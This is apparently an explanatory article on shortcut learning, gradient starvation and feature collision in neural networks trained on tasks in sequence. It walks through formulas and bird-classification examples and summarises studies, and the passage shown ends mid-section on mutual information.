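# Shortcut learning and feature collision in neural networks trained on tasks in sequence

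## Learning tasks in sequence, and what counts as a shortcut

Continual learning is the part of machine learning that deals with training data which arrive in stages. A network for recognising birds might see ten species this month and ten more the next, and by then the first photographs may be gone, or too numerous to go through again. Most work in the field concerns forgetting: the network learns the new species and loses the old ones. But there is a second way to fail. A neural network often learns much less about a class than its test scores suggest, because some easy cue, such as a colour or a background, was enough to get the training examples right. Researchers call this shortcut learning. If a later class happens to share the cue, the features that the network built for the old class and those it builds for the new one respond to the same thing, and the two classes become hard to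 tell apart. Recent work on continual learning calls that feature collision. (The same phrase names a data-poisoning technique, in which an attacker plants doctored training examples, and that is a different thing.)

### The classifier and its training

An image classifier of the usual kind has two parts. The first is a feature extractor $F$, a deep network that turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $u = F(x)$, the image's features. One can picture a single feature as a detector that gives a high value when there is, say, red plumage in the photograph, though real features are seldom so tidy. The second part is a linear layer: a matrix $V$ with one row of weights for every class. Each row, applied to the features, gives its class a score $s_k = v_k \cdot u$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

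$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

*Generative Feature Replay For Class-Incremental Learning* (2020) writes the classifier as the softmax of $V F(x)$. Suppose a photograph gets a score of 3 for cardinal, 1 for blue jay and 0 for goldfinch. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the network predicts "cardinal". The cross-entropy loss used in training is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct class. The loss is 0.17 if the bird is a cardinal and 2.17 if it is a blue jay.

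Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. A score of 3 for "cardinal" makes it the top answer only if every other name on the list scores lower. A new class adds a row to $V$ and a term to the denominator, so it can outscore an answer that used to be on top, even if the old weights don't change.

Training adjusts the weights of both parts until the average loss on the available examples is as small as possible. The general name for this is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, gives the standard statement. What one would like to minimise is the true risk

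$$R(w) = \int L(y, f(x,w))\, dP(x,y),$$

the expected loss of a classifier with weights $w$ over everything it might meet. Nobody knows the distribution $P$, so ERM puts the average over $\ell$ training examples in its place:

$$E(w) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell} L(y_i, f(x_i,w)).$$

Using $E$ in place of the true risk $R$ is justified under certain conditions. Vapnik assumes that the examples are drawn independently from the same fixed distribution that defines $R$. Then, if the set of possible classifiers is not too rich, a classifier with a low $E$ is likely to have a low $R$ once there are enough examples.

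That assumption can fail in two ways. The photographs a classifier is used on may differ from the ones it trained on, or the training set may cover only some of the classes because the others have not arrived yet. In the second case, $E(w)$ contains no term for the missing classes, so two sets of weights that separate the current classes equally well are equally good by the formula, even if one of them also encodes what will separate the later ones.

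### Three kinds of sequence

Problems that involve learning tasks in sequence vary greatly in difficulty. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) sorts them by the information the network is given at test time.

In task-incremental learning, the network learns to tell cats from dogs, then cows from horses, and at test time it is told which pair each photograph belongs to. In domain-incremental learning, the classes stay the same but the conditions change. For example, the network learns to recognise some objects indoors and later has to recognise the same objects outdoors. In class-incremental learning, the network again learns the two pairs of animals in sequence, but at test time it has to choose among all four animals without being told the pair. It therefore has to tell cats from cows, which it never had to do while learning either pair.

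If $X$ is the set of inputs, $C$ the set of tasks and $Y$ the set of labels within a task, the network has to learn a mapping $X \times C \to Y$ in the task-incremental setting, $X \to Y$ in the domain-incremental setting, and $X \to C \times Y$ in the class-incremental setting. Only in the class-incremental setting does the network have to choose between old and new classes for the same input, so feature collision is mainly a problem in that setting.

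### Forgetting and the usual remedies

Catastrophic forgetting is the rapid and drastic loss of old knowledge when a network trains on something new. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) recount in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks. McCloskey and Cohen, and then Ratcliff, showed in 1989 and 1990 that they do not. The same network can learn both tasks when examples of the two alternate, so the forgetting is not due to a lack of capacity.

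Replay imitates that alternation by storing some examples from earlier tasks and training on them again along with the new data. The training loss is usually the sum of the loss on the stored examples and the loss on the current ones. The stored set is normally small, so the network retrains on only a handful of photographs from each old class.

Expansion protects the old features by leaving them unchanged. Yan, Xie and He (2021) introduced the standard method, Dynamically Expandable Representation (DER). For each new task, DER freezes the existing feature extractor, trains a new one beside it, and concatenates both sets of features as input to the linear layer. It also keeps a memory of old examples. Because the old features are frozen, they cannot degrade or improve.

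Joint training uses the data from all tasks at once. It often requires too many resources to be a practical remedy, but it is the usual standard of comparison because it shows roughly how well the same network could perform if the data had not come in stages.

Other methods penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. The best known is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which makes a useful contrast with replay. The figures below are final test accuracies, in per cent, from the 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues. Their networks learned the ten handwritten digits in five tasks of two digits each.

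| Training | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence, no remedy | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
| EWC | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 |
| Replay, 100 stored images per class | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
| Joint training | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

An accuracy of 19.9% is about what a network would get if it classified the last two digits perfectly and labeled every other digit as one of those two. When the EWC network is given the right pair, it is correct 99% of the time, so it has kept what it learned about each pair. Without that information, it does hardly better than a network with no protection against forgetting. The researchers hypothesize that retaining the ability to tell 0 from 1 and 2 from 3 provides no way of comparing a 1 with a 2. Errors between classes that the network never learned together are called inter-task confusion.

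The comparison is imperfect because every task had its own output units in the task-incremental runs. Some of the collapse may therefore come from new classes crowding out old ones in a shared output layer. Still, lost knowledge alone probably doesn't explain that row. Replay also doesn't close the gap with joint training on harder images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, class-incremental training with 100 of the 500 images per class stored reached 37.6 per cent, against 49.8 per cent for joint training.

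### What makes a cue a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training images and on new images of the same kind, such as those in an ordinary test set, but fails on images that differ systematically from the training set. The intended solution works on all three kinds of images.

They illustrate this with a toy problem, telling stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small fully connected network did very well on new images with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes to other places, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to use position rather than shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. Shape, position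 and size all separate the training images, and shape is the right feature only because the people who set the problem intended it.

A cue is any property of the input that helps to predict the label. A shortcut is a cue, or a small set of cues, that works on the training data but fails under the conditions that matter. Whether something is a shortcut therefore depends on what the classifier is for.

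Larger models and more data have not solved this problem since 2020. In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) studied four robotic foundation models, which are large pretrained models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They fine-tuned each model on simulated tabletop tasks, with 500 demonstrations per task, and then added three to five unrelated objects to the table without changing the task. The success rate of one model, π0.5, fell from 0.90 to 0.58 on a coffee-making task and from 0.82 to 0.46 on a threading task.

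The drop alone would prove little, because clutter might also get in a robot's way. But even on the familiar, uncluttered tables, the model's attention hardly overlapped with the regions that a human annotator had marked as relevant (0.17, where 1 is full overlap). When the researchers added a training term that pulls attention towards those regions, success at the coffee task on the cluttered table rose to 0.85. The added term should not have helped so much if the objects had merely been blocking the arm.

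*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces shortcut learning to the make-up of large robot datasets, which combine many smaller datasets that each have little variety and differ greatly from one another. A network trained on tasks in sequence is in much the same position, except that its small datasets also come one after another. Models that handle both text and images also learn shortcuts. *PragMatch* (2026), a benchmark for such models, cites a 2025 finding by Chi and colleagues that such models answered questions about diagrams at better than chance with the diagrams removed.

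### Grass, red plumage and red cars

The literature on continual learning tends to use "spurious" for several things that need different treatment.

Cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, and Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows in a field but miss a cow on a beach. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) gives a similar thought experiment, in which a network labels green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. Grass is a spurious cue because it correlates with the label in the training data but isn't part of the animal. The definition in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) fits this case well. During training, a spurious feature carries information about the answer that the proper features lack, but in deployment it carries no such information.

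The red of a male cardinal does not fit that definition, because male cardinals are red wherever and whenever they are photographed. But other birds are red too, so red is a partial cue, meaning a real attribute of the class that is not enough to tell it from every other class. Texture is also a partial cue. In an example from Geirhos and colleagues, a network classifies a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as "elephant", because it treats one real attribute of elephants as enough to identify them.

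Some cues separate the classes within one task but not across the full sequence of tasks. Lesort (2022), in *Continual Feature Selection*, calls these local spurious features. In his example, a network has to separate cars from bikes when all the cars in its training data are red and all the bikes white. If the test images show other colours, colour is an ordinary spurious cue. Colour is a local spurious feature if the full sequence contains cars and bikes of every colour, but the current task has only red cars and white bikes. The training data as a whole then matches the test data, but the network has not yet been trained on all of it.

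This last category can overlap with either of the other two, because "local" depends on which data the network has seen so far, while "spurious" and "partial" describe how the cue relates to the class. Grass and red plumage can both be local cues. In Lesort's vocabulary, the cardinal's colour becomes a local spurious feature once a later task includes a second red bird, even though the colour's relation to the class was never spurious.

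This difference affects the remedy. A network should ignore grass, but it should keep using red, which helps it rule out blue jays, and learn other features to go with it. Lesort similarly notes that a colour which misleads for some classes can be valuable for others, so a blanket rule against using it would do harm. The causal diagram in *Counterfactual Feature Regularization for Expansion-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) separates background factors from small subsets of a class's real attributes. Each subset is sufficient for the current task but liable to omit attributes that a later class will make necessary.

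### The central claim

A network trained on one task after another tends to learn only the cues that separate the classes in the current task. When a later class shares those cues with an earlier one, the network confuses the two, even if it has forgotten nothing. Suppose a network first learns to tell cardinals from blue jays. Colour separates them, but a crest does not, because both birds have one. The network then learns to tell summer tanagers, which are red, from goldfinches, which are yellow. Colour separates these too, and the crest again does not help, because neither bird has one. The network can now classify both pairs perfectly, yet it may still label a photograph of a cardinal as a tanager, because neither task required it to learn the crest, the one attribute that would separate the two birds.

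The example shows only that this could happen, and the claim might fail for real networks in two ways. They might learn the crest anyway, along with many other features that the task did not require. Or they might miss it, but the missing crest might cause few of their errors compared with plain forgetting and the small number of stored examples. Whether they learn the crest depends on what happens to the training signal once an easy cue has already made the loss small.

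## Why training settles on a few easy cues

A network trained on a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every diagram could reach zero training loss either by learning to play chess or by learning to follow the arrows. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) borrow this thought experiment from earlier work and remark that learning to follow the arrows is harmful only if the network never learns chess.

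ERM does not favour either of the two solutions, because $E(w)$ measures only the loss on the book. Which one training finds depends on the optimiser, which changes the weights step by step, and the architecture, which determines what each small step can achieve.

The same holds for the cardinals and blue jays. Both have a crest, but a cardinal's bill is short and thick, and a jay's is longer. A tanager's bill is also longer than a cardinal's, so a network that learned both colour and bills in its first task could later tell cardinals from tanagers by their bills. ERM allows the network to learn bills but does not require it.

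### How an early cue uses up the training signal

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. For an image whose correct class is $y$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -\log p_y = -s_y + \log \sum_j e^{s_j}.$$

Differentiating with respect to the score of class $k$ gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k=y],$$

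which is the predicted probability minus the label, where the label is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. The cardinal with scores of 3, 1 and 0 for cardinal, blue jay and goldfinch has gradients of −0.16, 0.11 and 0.04. Descent moves against the gradient, so it raises the cardinal's score and lowers the other two.

With two classes, everything depends on the margin $m$, the score of the correct class minus the score of the other. Both gradients then have the size

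$$1 - p_y = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

The error is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. It scales the update to every weight in the network, including the weights that might have become a detector for bills. If colour alone has brought the photograph's margin to 5, the training signal from that photograph to the bill detector is about one seventy-fifth as strong as it was at the start.

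Suppose the network already has a colour detector that outputs +3 for cardinals and −3 for jays, and a bill detector that outputs +1 and −1. The final classifier gives each detector one weight, starting at zero. At every step the colour weight grows three times as fast as the bill weight, because each update is the same error multiplied by that detector's output. When the margin reaches 5, the colour weight is 1.5 and the bill weight is 0.5, so colour supplies 4.5 of the margin and the bill 0.5. Without the colour detector, the bill weight would have to reach 5 to produce the same margin. Training could continue, since the error never reaches exactly zero, but each further unit of margin takes almost three times as many steps as the one before.

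The imbalance can be much larger in a deep network, because the network has not yet learned to detect bills. The gradient that trains the bill detector is the error multiplied by the later layers' weight on its output, and that weight also starts small.

Zhang and colleagues give a bound for any number of classes. The gradient of the loss with respect to the features $u$ is $\sum_{k \neq y} p_k (v_k - v_y)$. If no row of the linear layer is longer than $W$, each difference $v_k - v_y$ is at most $2W$ long. Each wrong class has a probability of at most $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is now the margin over the best wrong class. With $K$ classes, therefore,

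$$\|\nabla_u L\| \le 2W(K-1)e^{-m}.$$

The bound is loose when there are many classes. The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to at most 1, so the gradient can't exceed $2W$. With 200 classes, the formula gives a tighter bound than $2W$ only when the margin exceeds 5.3. It also treats $W$ as fixed, although the weights of the linear layer usually grow during training. Even so, the important part of the bound is its exponential decay as the margin grows.

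The argument doesn't apply to photographs on which the easy cue gives the wrong answer. Such a photograph has a negative margin, so its error stays close to 1 and it keeps pushing the network towards other cues. How much a network learns beyond the easy cue should therefore depend on how many of these photographs the task includes, and a task with only cardinals and jays may have none.

### Gradient starvation

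*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) used the term "gradient starvation" for a case in which the most frequent features of a class slow down the learning of its rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues, whose analysis of the effect is the best known, later extended the idea to strong and weak features generally.

Their simplest demonstration used points in a plane that formed two classes. In one arrangement, no straight line separated the classes, and a two-layer network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes. The network learned to use horizontal position almost alone, with a boundary that ran very close to the points. Longer training did not restore the curved boundary, nor did weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation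 or a different optimiser.

To state the effect precisely, they consider a very wide network, whose output is nearly a linear function of its weights throughout training. Its behaviour on the training set then splits into separate directions, which they call features. Feature $j$ has a strength $s_j$, set by the data and the initial network, and the trained network has a response $z_j^*$ to it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

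$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d (s_1^2)} < 0,$$

so that making feature 1 stronger leaves the network with a weaker response to feature 2, even though nothing about feature 2 has changed. They prove that this happens for two classes and two features of unequal strength, when training examples contain a little of both. The proof assumes the nearly linear regime and only a slight mixing of the features, so for ordinary networks the evidence is experimental.

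### Penalising large scores

If large margins cut off the signal, one remedy is to prevent them. Pezeshki and colleagues proposed spectral decoupling, which replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large scores. For two classes, with labels $y = \pm 1$ and a single score $\hat y$, the loss becomes

$$\log\left(1+e^{-y\hat y}\right) + \frac{c}{2}\,\hat y^2.$$

With the penalty, raising the margin lowers the total loss only until the error $1/(1+e^m)$ has fallen to $cm$. With $c = 0.1$, that happens at a margin of about 1.6, and this best margin is the same for every example. A large weight on colour pushes a cardinal with very vivid plumage past it, while a small weight leaves a dull one short. Colour alone cannot give both birds the best margin, so other features become useful. In the nearly linear regime, the researchers show that the penalty removes the coupling through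 which a strong feature suppresses the learning of a weak one.

The researchers tested spectral decoupling on coloured handwritten digits, which the network had to sort into 0–4 and 5–9. Colour matched the label 90 per cent of the time in one part of the training data and 80 per cent in the other, but only 10 per cent of the time in the test data. Ordinary training scored 23.7 per cent on the test and spectral decoupling scored 68.4 per cent, while a network trained on grey images scored 73.0 per cent. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers used the test conditions to tune it.

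When the researchers erased the digits and left only the colour, both networks were right 9.4 per cent of the time, so both had learned colour. The ordinary network was completely confident in its answers. The other was less confident, so the shape of the digit could outweigh the colour when both were present. This is the right kind of repair for a partial cue such as red plumage.

The method also worked for telling blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up only 0.85 per cent of the training set. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 40 to 83 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 94.6 to 91.6 per cent. For this task the researchers used a variant with four settings to tune, two for each class.

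Large margins cannot be the whole explanation, though. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied linear networks on data in which most examples carry a shortcut and a few contradict it. As the spectral decoupling penalty becomes very strong, the decision boundary approaches the one that squared-error training produces. That boundary is still biased towards the shortcut, even though squared error does not reward ever larger margins.

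Their formula shows why. Suppose the examples form clusters whose centres lie at right angles to one another, each at distance 1 from the origin. The direction of a cluster then gets a weight of size

$$\frac{\pi}{\sigma^2 + \pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the cluster's share of the data and $\sigma^2$ is the variance within clusters. Take a shortcut cluster with 45 per cent of the data and a contradicting cluster with 5 per cent. If the variance is 1, their weights are 0.31 and 0.05. If it is 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.83. Rare evidence thus loses most of its weight when the examples are scattered, as real photographs are, and limiting the margin does not restore it. Lim and colleagues found the same pattern in a small nonlinear network. In a pretrained ResNet-18, a standard image network, the shortcut labels on two photographic datasets were also easier to learn by their measure than the true ones.

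### Simplicity bias

A cue's strength, as Pezeshki and colleagues define it, depends on the network as well as the data, so it is hard to determine from a set of photographs. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built data in which each cue's simplicity is defined exactly, as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify the data as well as that cue alone allows.

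A linear cue is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut separates them. In a slab cue, the classes alternate along a line. With five slabs, one class occupies the first, third and fifth and the other occupies the second and fourth, so separating them takes four cuts. Each cue alone completely determines the label.

The researchers trained networks on inputs with one linear cue and many five-slab cues. To find out which cues a network used, they shuffled a cue's values among the test examples, which removed its information about the label. Shuffling the linear cue lowered the network's score for ranking the two classes to 0.5, which is chance, while shuffling all the slab cues together left the score at a perfect 1.0. The result held with 249 slab cues, one linear cue and a network of 2,000 hidden units. Networks reached 100 per cent accuracy on the slab cues when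 the researchers removed the linear one, so neither capacity nor data was the obstacle.

They also prove the effect for a simplified version with one linear cue, one three-slab cue and otherwise pure noise. In a network with one hidden layer, the weights on the linear cue grow to a fixed size, while those on the slab cue hardly move from their initial values. The weights on the linear cue end up larger by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs. The proof uses the hinge loss, whose gradient becomes exactly zero once an example has a large enough margin, so the effect does not require cross-entropy.

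Networks can rely on the simpler cue even when it is less accurate. Shah and colleagues added noise to the linear cue so that it was right only 95 per cent of the time, and combined it with seven-slab cues that were always right. The networks still relied on the linear cue alone, so their test accuracy was about 95 per cent, although 100 per cent was possible. Neither averaging several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed inputs made them use the complex cues.

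In one test, researchers made images by joining a handwritten digit to a small photograph. One class always had a zero and a car, and the other had a one and a truck. Four standard image networks classified by the digit, and shuffling the photographs did not affect them. Yet one of the four could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained only on the photographs.

That result may be less absolute than it looked. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisited the same task and found that networks do attend to the photographs if the top ranks of their spectrum are treated as the most important features. On more natural data, *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports a pattern much like the one seen with the noisy linear cue. Texture classifiers learned from a few low-frequency components, the coarse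 variation in an image, although the many high-frequency components predicted the class better. They could learn from the fine detail once the coarse components no longer competed with it.

### Predictive cues and available cues

A cue can be easy for reasons other than needing few pieces in its decision boundary. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on images in which two features predicted the label equally well, and found that the networks mostly represented just one of them. They usually represented the one that a linear classifier could already read better from the untrained network.

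*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) then separated a cue's predictivity, which is how often it gives the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Earlier accounts had mixed the two together, as the theory of gradient starvation does in its concept of strength.

They generated data from two hidden numbers, $z_c$ for the core cue and $z_s$ for the shortcut. The core cue was right 90 per cent of the time, and the shortcut as often or less. To make the shortcut more available, they amplified its part of the input. They then compared each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data, because the two cues are correlated and even an ideal classifier would make some use of the shortcut. A network's shortcut bias is how much more it relies on the shortcut than that classifier does,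 on a scale from −1 to 1.

When both cues were right 90 per cent of the time, the networks favoured the more available one. With enough amplification, they favoured the shortcut even when it was less predictive, and one such network had a bias of 0.53. The bias was larger in deeper networks, and larger in nonlinear networks than in linear ones. In images, size had the same effect as amplification. The researchers drew a circle and a square, each in a colour that partly predicted the label, and ResNet-18 favoured the larger shape even when its colour was the less reliable cue. This may help to explain why backgrounds, which fill most of a photograph, so often become shortcuts.

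Their theory for very wide two-layer networks expresses the trade-off as a formula. Let $a_i$ be the amplification of cue $i$ and $\mu_i$ the distance of its class averages from zero, which grows with its predictivity. A network with ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product $a_i\mu_i$. A cue that is right 85 per cent of the time therefore has more influence than one that is right 90 per cent of the time if its amplification is more than about a quarter greater. The formula gives only the direction of the bias, which could be slight because the difference in sensitivity first appears in the ninth derivative of their measure.

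For linear networks, the same theory predicts no bias. This seems to contradict the calculation with colour and bills, where the classifier was linear and colour still accounted for nine tenths of the margin. The difference is probably that the classes in Hermann and colleagues' data overlap. No classifier can get every example right, so the error never approaches zero, and training keeps adjusting a linear model until both cues are weighted correctly. The cardinals and jays did not overlap, and training stopped making progress long before reaching that point.

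The researchers used photographs of birds on land and water backgrounds. They kept the bird 99 per cent predictive of the label and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, ResNet-18's accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background fell, and it fell further than an ideal classifier's would. Accuracy on these birds improved when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or took out the background's colour.

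### A theorem about a spurious cue

Most proofs so far treat the network as nearly linear, which leaves out how it builds new features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows that process from start to finish in a small nonlinear network. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual training method and estimates each step from a batch of examples.

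Every input in the problem is a list of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two, $y = -x_1x_2$, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ alone carries any information about the label, and no weighted sum of the two is enough to determine it, so the network has to combine them nonlinearly. The third number, $x_3$, is a spurious cue. It equals the label in a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the examples (the majority) and has the opposite sign in the remaining fraction $\lambda$ (the minority). All the other numbers are random.

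The network has $p$ hidden units,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j \max(0,\, w_j \cdot x),$$

and predicts the sign of $f(x)$. Training adjusts both layers together, starts from very small weights of size $\theta$ and uses a fresh batch of examples at each step. LaBonte and Muthukumar track how much of each unit's weight vector points along $x_3$, how much points in the direction that helps with XOR, and how much points elsewhere.

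In a very short first phase, the weight on $x_3$ in each unit takes the same sign as the unit's output weight $a_j$. The unit now pushes the prediction in the direction of $x_3$. From then on the spurious weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ grows exponentially, by an amount of the order of

$$\eta\left(|w_{\text{sp}}| + \theta\right)$$

at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

The XOR part can also grow exponentially in this period, but its initial gradient is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. A unit learns about $x_1x_2$ only from inputs on which its XOR part is large enough to decide whether the unit switches on. With small random weights, the other $d-2$ numbers nearly always decide that. Learning the spurious cue doesn't depend on such inputs, because $x_3$ alone is correlated with the label. After about $\log\log d/\eta$ steps, the network's answer is $x_3$ on almost every input.

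Up to this point the XOR part is only late. The suppression begins in the last phase, which takes up most of the training. By now the margins have settled near a common size $\bar\gamma$, positive for the majority and negative for the minority, and the spurious weight changes by about

$$\eta\, w_{\text{sp}}\left(1-\lambda-\frac{1}{1+e^{-\bar\gamma}}\right).$$

The bracket shrinks as $\bar\gamma$ grows, so the spurious weight keeps growing, but more and more slowly. The larger margins multiply the growth of the XOR part by $e^{-\bar\gamma}$, the same exponential as in the bound of Zhang and colleagues. The large weight on $x_3$ also comes to determine whether each unit switches on, so the XOR part has an effect even less often.

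Margalit Glasgow had earlier established how many steps a network of this kind needs to learn XOR when $x_3$ is pure noise, and the theorem covers about as many. With the larger of the theorem's two starting scales, the number of examples is also about the same, up to logarithmic factors. After these steps, accuracy tends to 100 per cent on the majority and to zero on the minority as $d$ grows. The spurious cue alone therefore determines whether the network learns XOR.

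The result holds for two-layer networks with inputs of ±1, one useful feature and one spurious cue, trained on large batches that are never reused. The most restrictive assumption is that $\lambda$ is much smaller than $1/\log d$, so the minority nearly disappears as the inputs get longer. If $\lambda$ stays constant, the minority examples, with their errors close to 1, eventually stop the spurious weight from growing and make it shrink. In simulations with $d = 100$ and a large enough minority, several units then learned XOR after about 500 steps. Other units kept relying on the spurious cue, so the network ended up with a separate group of units for each feature.

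LaBonte and Muthukumar also estimate how long the spurious cue dominates in an idealised model of a single unit. If the minority makes up a fraction $\lambda$ of the data, the XOR part grows at a rate of $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$. This rate is 0.41 for a minority of 25 per cent and 0.014 for one of 0.1 per cent, so the spurious cue dominates for longer when exceptions are rarer.

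A spurious cue such as grass would rarely have almost no counterexamples, since some cows stand on beaches. When a network learns tasks in sequence, this is closer to the normal case. For example, red separates cardinals from blue jays in nearly every photograph of the males, and the red birds that would be exceptions appear only in a later task.

### Easy cues and the smallest sufficient set

The theories describe a preference for cues that are easy to learn, but none of these results shows that gradient descent finds the smallest set of cues sufficient for the task. If the colour and bill detectors had been equally strong, training would have given them equal weights, although either would have been enough. Hermann and Lampinen's networks did mostly settle on one feature of a pair, so real networks can come close to a minimal set. But a network can also keep several easy cues, and one of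 them may happen to separate a class introduced later. Zhang and colleagues are therefore right to write only that ERM "may favor" a limited set of cues.

"Easy" also has no single agreed meaning. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out that the literature uses several non-equivalent notions of simplicity, such as low frequency and a small number of linear regions. A cue can be simple by one measure and complex by another, so it is risky to predict from the synthetic experiments which attribute of a bird a network will rely on.

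The preference also changes with the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes a theoretical result that, in two-layer linear networks, ordinary gradient descent learns the components of the data one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Spectral gradient descent, which the paper uses as a model of the newer Muon optimiser, learns them all at the same speed. That removes one source of the bias, but the paper also cites evidence that faster learning can make a network rely more on spurious features.

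More data can also change which cues a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a trade-off between the length of a rule and the length of the list of its mistakes. A complex rule is favored only when there are enough examples for it to shorten the list by more than it lengthens the rule. In the paper's experiments, networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features roughly as this predicts as the training data grew. But if the simple cue makes no mistakes, a complex feature cannot shorten the list, so on this account more photographs of cardinals and jays would not by themselves lead a network to learn bills.

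A classifier may contain a feature it doesn't use, so these experiments on reliance don't show whether the neglected features are absent or just unused. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that starvation can be useful because it protects a network from overfitting when the dominant cues also work on the test data.

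## Why cues that suffice for one task fail when new classes arrive

A network can use colour alone to tell cardinals from blue jays without making mistakes. The mistakes begin when a later task adds the summer tanager, which is also red, after the network has finished learning about cardinals. Cardinals still look the same, but "red" now fits two species on the list instead of one.

### Features that work only within a task

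Lesort (2023), in *Spurious Features in Continual Learning*, gives a formal definition of such cues. Suppose that every example either has a feature $z$ or lacks it, and let $c(D,z,y)$ be the correlation, in the data set $D$, between having the feature and belonging to class $y$. The feature is discriminative for $y$ in $D$ if

$$c(D,z,y) \gg c(D,z,y') \quad \text{for every other class } y' \text{ in } D.$$

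A local spurious feature passes this test on the data of one task, $T_t$. On the data of the whole sequence, $C_T$, it fails, because there is at least one class $y''$ for which

$$c(C_T,z,y) \not\gg c(C_T,z,y'').$$

In Lesort's example, the first task has blue cars and yellow bikes, and the second has yellow cars and blue bikes. The correlation between "blue" and "car" is 1 in the first task and −1 in the second. If there are equally many pictures of each kind, the correlation is 0 in the two tasks combined. Colour alone is enough to solve either task, but it does no better than chance on a test set with cars and bikes in both colours.

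That test set has the same make-up as the two training sets combined, so the failure doesn't depend on a shift between training and test data.

In the example of cars and bikes, both tasks have the same two classes, but their colours change. In class-incremental learning, a feature can fail even if the old classes look the same as before. Red has a correlation of 1 with cardinals as long as the only other birds are blue jays. Once tanagers and goldfinches are added, with all four birds in equal numbers, red has a correlation of 0.58 with both cardinals and tanagers, so it fails the test.

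Lesort sorts features by where they pass the test:

| Type of feature | Current task | Whole sequence | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | yes | yes | yes |
| Spurious | yes | yes | no |
| Local | yes | ? | ? |
| Local spurious | yes | no | no |

The practical difficulty is that nobody can tell from the current data whether a useful feature will turn out to be good or spurious. During a task, every useful feature is only local, and the answer depends on classes that have not arrived.

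In the longer 2022 version of this work, Lesort points out that methods such as EWC, which protect the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, can preserve a rule that the next task contradicts. If a network has separated cars from bikes by colour, EWC protects the weights that respond to colour. The loss on the old task may have to rise for a while before the network can reach a better solution. Replay avoids this problem because a few stored examples of blue cars among the blue bikes are evidence against the colour rule, but it takes more computation as the number of tasks grows.

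The definition is limited because it tests each feature separately. Among the four species, tanagers and cardinals are both red, and jays and cardinals both have crests, so neither feature alone is discriminative for the cardinal. But the cardinal is the only one of the four that is red and has a crest. Determining whether a network can tell all the classes apart therefore requires considering its features together.

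### Enough for each task, too little for all of them

Song, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *InfoCL*, do this with information theory. The mutual information between two quantities $A$ and $B$ is

$$I(A;B) = H(A) - H(A \mid B),$$

where the entropy $H(A)$ measures the uncertainty about $A$, and $H(A \mid B)$ the uncertainty that remains once $B$ is known. With four equally common species, for example, the uncertainty about the species is 2 bits. A feature that narrows the choice to two species has 1 bit of information about it.

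Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the label and $Z$ the representation, meaning the features that the network computes from $X$. Since $Z$ comes from $X$ alone, it can't contain more information about the label than $X$ does. A representation is sufficient if it contains just as much:

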